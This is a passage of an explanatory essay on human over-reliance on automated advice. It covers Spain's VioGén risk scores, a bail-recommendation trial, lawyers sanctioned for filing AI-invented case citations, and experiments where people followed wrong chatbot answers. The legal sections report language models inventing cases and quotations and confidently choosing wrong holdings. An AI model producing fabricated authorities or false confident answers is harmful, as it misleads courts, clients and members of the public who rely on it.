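It is also hard to tell which scores are wrong. A level expresses a probability, so an attack on a woman rated low doesn't prove that her rating was a mistake. One could compare women with the same automatic level and check whether those whose level an officer raised suffered more attacks later. But those women would also have received more protection, which could hide the officer's good judgement. A better test would be to have independent specialists rate a sample of files without seeing the score or what happened afterwards. The share of scores they considered too low would estimate *e*, and the share of those that officers had kept would estimate *r*. The BBC quotes the criminologist Juan José Medina as saying that nobody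 has systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

Overruling risk tools more often would not necessarily help. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues studied American federal officers who supervise people after a conviction and can change the risk level a tool assigns. Nearly all of the officers' changes raised the level, and the changes did not improve the tool's predictions.

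Sometimes the police accept a risk score without having collected the evidence they would need to correct it. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but the Times found that the police had interviewed neither group.

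### Why an officer might keep a doubtful score

Workload is the simplest explanation. A commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Checking a score means finding witnesses and reading old files, while accepting it takes no extra time. Skitka's students had a similar problem because they were also busy with a joystick task.

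Protection is also scarce. The BBC reports that VioGén rates nine or ten women a month in Málaga alone as being at extreme risk, and each needs a 24-hour guard. An officer who raises a risk level therefore gives colleagues work they may not have time for, possibly at the expense of another woman's protection. The officer might keep a score she doubts because there are no extra patrols to send. Researchers would record this as over-reliance, but training her to be more sceptical would not help.

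Fear of blame may also push officers to accept the score. An officer who keeps the level has followed the standard procedure, even if the man attacks. If she raises it and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the patrols prevented an attack or were wasted. The Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo told the Times that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame the human supervisor when it fails. If so, an officer who accepts the score can still be blamed. Accepting the score also did not protect the state after Stefany González Escarraman's husband killed her in 2016, about a month after she received a negligible risk rating. Her family later won a verdict against the state for failing to measure her risk adequately.

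Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, also points to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. She argues that a level such as "low risk" works as a decision in advance because it comes with a set of police measures already attached. This is plausible, but her argument rests on the 95% figure and general psychology, so it can't show how much anchoring matters compared with workload. The ministry's records could help separate the causes. If scarcity is the main one, the records should show officers raising the risk level less often where patrols are short, even in similar cases.

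A risk level can also influence people who never saw the interview. The judge who refused Escarraman a restraining order cited her VioGén rating and her husband's clean record. Hemid's brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because her score was low. But judges do not always follow the level. One in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women at the lowest levels and sometimes finds no danger in cases rated medium or high. A court needs evidence of its own to be a useful second check, because a court that relies on the police file largely repeats the first assessment.

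### The 2025 overhaul

The ministry announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June. The changes came after the Times investigation, but officials said they had long been planned, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

The protocol removes the negligible level, partly because some women rated negligible later suffered serious attacks. It defines low risk as roughly the risk expected for an average woman among the victims. This is more accurate than calling the risk negligible, but a new label does not make the formula better at distinguishing women at higher risk from those at lower risk. In late 2024 about 85% of active cases were already at one of the two lowest levels.

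Other changes could do more. Officers must try to check the woman's account against other sources and answer "don't know" as rarely as possible. They can redo the form for up to 72 hours before the final version goes to the court. For women at medium risk or above, the first reassessment must take place within 15 days. Lina, the woman in the BBC's headline, died in February 2025, three weeks after she was rated at medium risk. The police still had more than a week left to follow up.

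The police must also tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed knew their level. A woman who learns that her level is low, and why, can use evidence the officer lacks to point out what the form missed.

The Ministerio del Interior has kept the one-way rule, so officers can still raise a level but not lower it. The formula does not learn from new cases. Protection measures are compulsory, and if a unit can't provide them, the officer must record the problem in the system and alert someone who can assign more staff. Officers therefore no longer have to choose between an honest rating and one their unit can act on, though this works only if the extra staff are sent.

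No test of VioGén 2's accuracy seems to have been published yet. IAEST's *Violencia de género. Diciembre 2025* (2026), a bulletin from Aragon's statistics office, gives 103,942 active cases in Spain at the end of 2025, about 2% more than a year earlier. Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Junio 2026* (2026) counts 26 women killed by partners or former partners in the first half of 2026. Neither number shows whether VioGén 2 works. About three-quarters of the women killed between 2007 and 2024 had never been in the system, and the number killed each year is small enough to vary a good deal by chance.

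### A randomised trial in Dane County

The evidence from Wisconsin is stronger because researchers controlled when the judge saw the score. At a first hearing in Dane County, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to go free. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to produce separate scores for the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime, and committing a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local considerations and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond.

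In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests. The software calculated a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random half. The arrested people didn't know which half they were in, so the recommendation could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision.

If a judge sets bail, nobody can observe whether the person would have committed a crime if released without it. The trial could still compare its two groups because assignment was random. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number *N* would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases 600 of those *N* people without bail when the recommendation is visible and 580 when it is hidden, the numbers of unnecessary bail decisions are *N* − 600 and *N* − 580, which differ by 20 whatever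 *N* is.

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2) but did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. Neither unnecessary bail nor releases followed by a new crime changed by more than chance could explain.

In the trial, the judge's decisions matched roughly 70% of the recommendations that the judge never saw, so that much agreement can occur without any influence from the software. If the researchers had recorded agreement only when the recommendation was visible, they might have overestimated the software's influence several times over. Nobody has a comparable figure for VioGén, so it is impossible to say how much of the 95% agreement comes from seeing the score.

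When the judge and the formula disagreed, the formula usually recommended the harsher decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues had no cases decided by the formula alone, but they could calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would have performed. Following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and its decisions were too harsh in the same way.

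Whether this makes the formula worse overall depends on the relative weight given to the two kinds of mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues measure total harm as the share of people released who commit a new crime, plus *ℓ* times the share who receive unnecessary bail. The judge alone did clearly better than the formula alone when *ℓ* was at least 1.78, meaning that unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. At lower values, including 1, where the two mistakes are equally bad, the comparison was inconclusive. The formula was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100.

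Still, the judge's review had value, because more people who posed no threat would have had to pay bail if the county had simply adopted the recommendations. The judge may nonetheless have been wrong to overrule the formula in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the formula recommended bail and cases where it recommended release, and did not find that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at choosing when to overrule it.

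The result is a partial exception to Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people who are better than the AI usually improve further with its help. The reason may be that a judge probably already knows an arrested person's age and record, so a score based on them adds little. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for cases in which the recommendation would help and found only those with high scores for both missing court and new crime, plus a warning of violence. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

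These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, all from a single county. Cash bail is also not the same as detention, since some people pay it and others stay in jail for unrelated reasons. The full data may show a benefit or harm too small to detect in this sample.

### When a score changes priorities

Accuracy figures treat the decision as a prediction, but a judge also has to consider how bail would affect someone's job or children. A risk score quantifies the risk but not those effects. Seeing it could make the judge give risk more weight, even if it doesn't change how large the judge believes the risk to be.

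A risk score could change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk, as the measure of harm in the Wisconsin trial shows. Suppose a judge thinks that someone has a probability *p* of committing a crime if released, and that unnecessary bail is *ℓ* times as bad as a new crime. Releasing the person has an expected harm of *p*, and setting bail has an expected harm of *ℓ*(1 − *p*), so the judge minimises expected harm by setting bail when *p* is above *ℓ*/(1 + *ℓ*). If the judge considers unnecessary bail twice as bad as a new crime, the threshold is 67%. If seeing a score makes the two seem equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%, and someone with an estimated risk of 60% would then have to pay bail.

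Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested for this kind of change in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans, with or without a risk score. The scores improved people's predictions, but they also changed how people factored risk into their decisions, which a test of predictive accuracy alone would have missed. In the pretrial task, participants became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. In the loan task, they became more cautious, which reduced aid by 8.3%.

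The participants were not judges or loan officers, and professionals may have firmer views about what matters. The Wisconsin trial found no clear sign of a shift in priorities. A judge who had become more cautious should have imposed more unnecessary bail and released fewer people who went on to commit crimes, but neither number changed measurably. The possibility of such a shift is still a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately, because it can raise one and lower the other without changing total accuracy.

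In Spain, the danger may instead be that a low risk level could lead an officer to give less weight to a woman's fear, or to a threat that the form doesn't capture well. Green and Chen's experiment doesn't test this, since their participants made decisions about defendants and borrowers.

### Testing the scores and their users

Recalibration, which adjusts the formula or its thresholds to fit new evidence, can reduce wrong scores but doesn't directly affect whether officers catch the remaining ones. In 2019 the Spanish ministry added a second calculation to VioGén for the risk of lethal violence, based on the 13 indicators that correlated with killings, which can automatically raise a woman's risk level. AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The change was worthwhile if those cases included more of the women in serious danger, but each high rating requires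 police time. Without more officers, a lower threshold could mean less protection for each woman.

Officials could also be asked to write down their reasons. If they must do so only when they overrule a score, accepting it is easier, which encourages over-reliance. The Spanish protocol lets officers add observations when they change a risk level. Asking them for a sentence on what would have justified a higher level, even when they keep the current one, would make the two choices take more similar effort. But busy officers may paste in the same sentence each time, and telling Skitka's students to verify everything did not reliably help. A short explanation for a random sample of cases, read by a supervisor, is more likely to be useful than a compulsory box on every form.

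Independent audits can detect problems that no officer sees in a single case. Eticas says it has offered the ministry a free, confidential audit several times since 2018, without result. It then tried to reconstruct VioGén's workings from interviews and public records. Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the findings because Eticas didn't have the data, and told the BBC that an external audit could put women's security at risk. The first objection is fair, but the ministry could remove it by sharing the data. Catalonia already publishes anonymised records from RisCanvi, a tool that estimates risk among prisoners, and Martínez Garay recommends the same for VioGén. The team found signs that VioGén protects foreign-born women less well, but had too little data to be confident. Lawyers disagree on whether VioGén counts as AI under European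 law, but an audit would be useful either way.

An audit of the formula would not show how officers respond to it, which takes an experiment like the one in Dane County. Ideally this happens before a tool spreads, while officials can still decide without it. Withholding VioGén from half of the women who report violence would be hard to defend now that the police depend on it. Instead, officers in a random group of cases could record their own risk level before seeing the automatic one, as Agudo suggests. The woman would receive whichever level is higher, so no one would lose protection. Researchers could count how often officers first chose a higher level than the system, then wanted to lower it to match after seeing the system's score. Some of those changes would be sensible, and comparing them with later attacks and with blind ratings by specialists would help show which were not.

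## Lawyers who filed invented case citations

Unlike a Spanish police officer, who cannot look up whether a risk score is right, a lawyer who gets the name of a court case from a chatbot can look it up, often with a single search. Even so, courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,300 cases in which someone relied on material an AI had made up, most often citations of earlier court decisions.

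### From prompt to filing

Lawyers in the United States and many other countries support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A citation names the parties and tells the reader where to find the decision. For example, "449 F.3d 1209" means page 1209 of volume 449 of a series called the Federal Reporter. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that this fixed format makes citations easy for an AI to imitate. When a lawyer asks a language model for cases that support a point, it may produce a plausible name and number for a decision that no court made, often with a quotation. If the lawyer doesn't look it up, only the opponent or the judge can still catch the error.

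The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his online database, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. One of the lawyers said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could produce nonsense, according to Fortune's *Prone to hallucinations and bias* (2023).

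### A patent case in Kansas

Two years later, that excuse was much less believable. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas gives an unusually full account of how several lawyers let the same errors through. Lexos claimed that the retailer Overstock had infringed its patents on changing the cursor image on a website. Lexos's technical expert had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", so Overstock asked the judge to exclude his evidence. Overstock argued that Lexos could not prove its case without it.

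One of Lexos's lawyers used generative AI to research and draft the response, and filed it on 7 July 2025 without checking the citations. Judge Julie Robinson found errors involving 11 cited cases. Only one of them, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist. The brief quoted it for the rule that courts should prefer milder remedies to excluding evidence when an error was inadvertent, which would have helped Lexos. The case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled.

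The other ten cases were real. The brief included an invented quotation from one of them, *Liquid Dynamics*, stating that courts should not exclude experts simply for using a wrong definition, but the appeals court in that case had approved excluding expert evidence that relied on a wrong definition. Elsewhere the brief stated the law correctly but attributed a quotation to the wrong decision. Checking whether each citation led to the named case would have exposed only two of the 11: *Hockett*, and a real case with the wrong reference.

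Five lawyers had signed the documents. The lead lawyer never looked at them before they went to the court, and another was working on a different motion. A local lawyer in Kansas received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full. None of the citations looked odd to him, so he relied on the colleagues who had written the drafts.

Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table for the court. Eight days later Lexos asked to file a corrected version, but the court refused in December 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1576* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Robinson ruled that all five lawyers had broken the rule that makes lawyers responsible for what they sign. She released one from further sanctions. The fines totalled $12,000, Merken reports in *Judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated submissions in patent case*.

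### Why nobody looked

Time pressure was part of the reason. Nobody at Lexos's law firms asked for an extension, and the lawyer who wrote the brief had two close relatives in hospital, both of whom died that summer. Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Axios's *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes research on service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

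The local lawyer did spend time on the brief, but an invented citation has the same form as a real one, so even a careful reader can't spot it without looking it up. He trusted his colleagues instead of doing that. The brief carried five signatures, but its author hadn't checked the citations, and the other signers relied on that draft.

Lawyers probably also check less when earlier citations have turned out to be correct. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% of those from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name, compared with 1.23% from the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations from that version would have an 88% chance of containing no such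 error. A lawyer who checked five of these briefs would have a 54% chance of finding no errors and might reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time, although the sixth brief would be just as likely to contain one. With GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, the error rate was 6.57%, so about half of ten-citation briefs would contain at least one error.

Some lawyers don't check a chatbot's work even after a warning. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented.

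Opponents and judges don't always catch the errors either. A Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the nonexistent cases his opponent cited, according to the ABA Journal. In October 2026 a federal appeals court removed a judge from a Mississippi case. The judge's law clerk had used AI to draft an order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order cited a decision and quoted legislation that did not exist.

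### Research tools that retrieve real documents

Companies that sell legal databases have tried to prevent invented citations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches for real documents and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Some vendors advertised the results as free of hallucinations, the usual term for content an AI invents. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of such tools, meaning that the researchers fixed their method in advance. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

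Those figures describe products from 2024. The underlying models have improved a great deal since, but lawyers still get into trouble using these tools. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. Such cases show that errors happen, but they don't show how often.

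One likely cause is that a model may use the closest match when a search doesn't find the right case, instead of reporting that it has nothing suitable. A more recent paper, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), tested this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose which of several holdings (a court's ruling on a legal point) the case stood for. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages.

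The test probably exaggerates the problem for the best current systems. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, and those that could reason step by step ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The models also had to choose from a fixed list, whereas a research tool can search again. But the test shows how a system can cite only real cases and still give a lawyer the wrong one.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

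A real case can still be useless to a lawyer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if the source supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings. A dissenting opinion, for example, doesn't carry the same authority as the decision it disagrees with.

According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises a separate analysis of 3,609 individual errors, in which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Both counts probably understate the share of misrepresented cases, because someone has to read a decision to discover that a brief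 has misdescribed it.

Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements attributed to real cases. The brief in that appeal contained 16 fabricated quotations. It also cited a decision as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when the court had upheld the penalty.

### What the database can show

Charlotin began his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and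 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would total about 200, although recent decisions may take time to reach the database.

Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. In Britain, 64% of the entries in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* concern people representing themselves and 18% concern lawyers. Lee warns that this doesn't establish which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how often each uses AI.

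The same gap makes the trend hard to interpret. American cases involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 by mid-October 2026. If lawyers filed the same number of AI-assisted documents in both periods, the share with a recorded error rose by 74%, but if they filed five times as many in the second period, it fell by about 65%.

The database also misses an unknown number of errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they spot, and that most rulings come from state trial courts whose decisions are hard to search.

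Charlotin attributes the recent fall largely to better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* gives this some support. It describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, in which the newest models almost never cited academic sources that didn't exist. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in legal citations, but the newest ChatGPT model they tested was a year old by the time of Charlotin's count. Judges may also have become less likely to write about a familiar problem, or lawyers may have become more careful. Better models are the most convincing explanation for a fall in invented cases, but these models can still misdescribe real cases, and those errors are less likely to reach the database.

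Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem for courts. He may be right about invented cases, given how many documents courts receive, but a count of detected errors can't establish how many errors judges have missed.

### Fines and certificates

Courts have responded mainly by punishing the lawyers. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an appeals court ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees, for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations, and held that lawyers must read everything they cite, whatever its origin. Most penalties are smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure for only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median of those was $3,000.

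A fine of that size gives a busy lawyer little financial reason to check. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours worth $600, and an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, which the opponent or judge would notice half the time. Even if every discovery led to a $3,000 fine, not checking would cost $150 on average. These figures are hypothetical, and they leave out the larger harm from a lost client, a damaged reputation or a suspension, which probably deters lawyers more than the fine does.

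There is no good evidence on whether sanctions reduce errors. Recorded cases rose steeply in the years after *Mata*, but so did the use of AI, and the fall in 2026 coincided with tougher penalties and better models. Some lawyers have reoffended. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited a made-up precedent, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and was then sanctioned by the state's supreme court over later filings. Sanctions may do more to encourage honesty once someone has found an error. Elrod fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

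The Fifth Circuit, Elrod's court, proposed a rule requiring everyone who files a document to declare either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the proposal after commenters objected that existing rules already required accuracy. But Florida now requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir describes similar proposals in California and Texas.

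The Kansas case gives a reason to doubt that another declaration will help much. Lawyers already vouch for a filing by signing it, and five lawyers in that case signed without checking. A declaration could still help people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, particularly those without a lawyer.

### Software that checks citations

Automated checking is better supported, though so far only by prepared tests. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from court briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They also added AI-generated descriptions of real cases, and most of these descriptions were wrong. AI agents could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows how GPT-5 did on each type of error.

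| Error | What a check requires | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Searching for the citation | Over 80% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | Searching for the citation and comparing names | Over 80% |
| Wrong page number | Opening the cited page | 53% |
| False quotation | Searching the decision for the words | 95% |
| The case does not support the claim | Reading the decision | 83% |

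GPT-5 found 84% of all the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors but raised fewer false alarms, with 76% of its flags correct. In real briefs with fewer mistakes, a larger share of the warnings would be false. The agents also found more than ten genuine citation errors that human authors had made before chatbots existed.

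A second model can also filter citations. Demir tested "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Accepting the best ordinary model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations, and a person would review the rest. This filtering also leads to more unnecessary reviews. The most cautious decision model chose no holding in 26% of passages where the right one was available, compared with fewer than 8% for the ordinary models. For a lawyer, the extra reviews are usually worthwhile because an unnecessary look-up does far less harm than a false citation in a brief.

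Links to the source passage make it easier for lawyers to check citations. Trying to link to *Hockett* would have exposed it at once, because there was no source. The link to *Liquid Dynamics* would have worked, but the lawyer would still have had to read the passage to learn that it contradicted him. Working links could even make a brief look already checked. To find out whether links reduce errors, researchers would need to measure how often lawyers open them and whether those who do catch more misdescribed cases.

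All of these checks depend on access to the decisions. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a look-up in CourtListener, a free American database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, wrongly flagged 66% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Page numbers are often available only in commercial databases, some of which charge up to $100 per search. In Canada, where a free public database covers all the courts, a tribunal could fairly tell someone without a lawyer that checking a case takes "a simple search". An American without a lawyer may only be able to check a chatbot's citations by asking another chatbot.

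## Members of the public who ask a chatbot

Members of the public often ask a chatbot because they lack the knowledge to judge its answer, and nobody requires them to check it. The professionals in the earlier cases could compare the AI's advice with what they already knew. Some also had a second reader, and the lawyers had a duty to check what they signed. When someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, usually nobody else sees the answer, although if she uses one to represent herself in court, the judge or her opponent may look up her citations.

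One in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). A little medical training may not be enough to catch a chatbot's mistakes. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 participants in which novice medical students received AI explanations. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly help.

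### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They studied it with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

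In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants used the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

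The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without the chatbot, 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer, and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include puzzles on which people ignored the chatbot. If its wrong answers did harm only on the puzzles where people used it, they lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points.

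People with the chatbot were slightly more accurate overall than people without it, at about 51%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. At those rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong more than about 64% of the time for access to it to lower overall accuracy. It can therefore be reasonable for someone who finds the puzzles hard to follow a chatbot without much thought.

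Participants had little idea when following the chatbot was leading them to wrong answers. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, and their confidence did not fall measurably when they had received more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave infer a lack of scrutiny from how often participants followed the chatbot, but they did not observe it directly. Someone who read a wrong explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data.

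In a second experiment with 485 people, a 30-second limit on each puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit had no clear effect on how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. People in a hurry can gain a great deal from a chatbot, but their results depend largely on its accuracy. Under the time limit, those who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

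### Film questions that the chatbot got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people with a chatbot still recognise when they don't know something. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

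In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the chatbot and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, which used prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money depended on the answers, people were right 27.5% of the time without the chatbot and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Advice reduced declining just as much when it appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

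People should say "I don't know" less often when they can use a chatbot that is usually right, so that change alone would not be a sign of over-reliance. Making the advice wrong removes the benefit of using the chatbot. It also shows that the chatbot did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% means that some people gave up answers they would have got right.

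Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that sensible delegation can't explain the result, but this is clear only in hindsight. Participants did not know that the questions were designed to mislead the chatbot. The researchers also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly. All three failed only on the hardest question, about a character's car. Someone used to chatbots like these had good reason to expect a right answer. A confidence of 76 would be about right for a chatbot that answers three-quarters of such questions correctly.

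The experiments set *e* close to 1 in the formula *e* × *r*, so the harm depends almost entirely on *r*. They therefore test reliance well but are a poor guide to whether chatbots help people in everyday life, where *e* is usually much lower. It is also unknown whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the advice were usually right.

People don't follow every adviser this readily. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's opinion. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. The participants gave their own judgement too much weight, which reduced their accuracy most when they were advised by the best advisers. One possible reason for the difference is that many people had no opinion about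 the turtle to defend. The ChatBench participants who answered before seeing any advice were also more resistant to it.

People's attitudes to AI may also affect how much they rely on it. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to distinguish photographs of real faces from AI-made ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. People with more positive attitudes to AI did worse when the guidance supposedly came from an AI, but people who trusted others more did no worse when it supposedly came from humans. This suggests that the supposed source of guidance can affect reliance, although people who like AI may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

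### Medical advice for ten imaginary patients

Describing an illness to a chatbot is harder than entering the puzzles and film questions, which were easy to type or which the survey sent automatically. Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, tested this with 1,298 people in Britain between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, written as though the illness were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.

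Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups of participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a website they trusted. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
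|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

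Much of the benefit was lost before the chatbot gave its advice. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% in conversation. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of these the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask for what was missing, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

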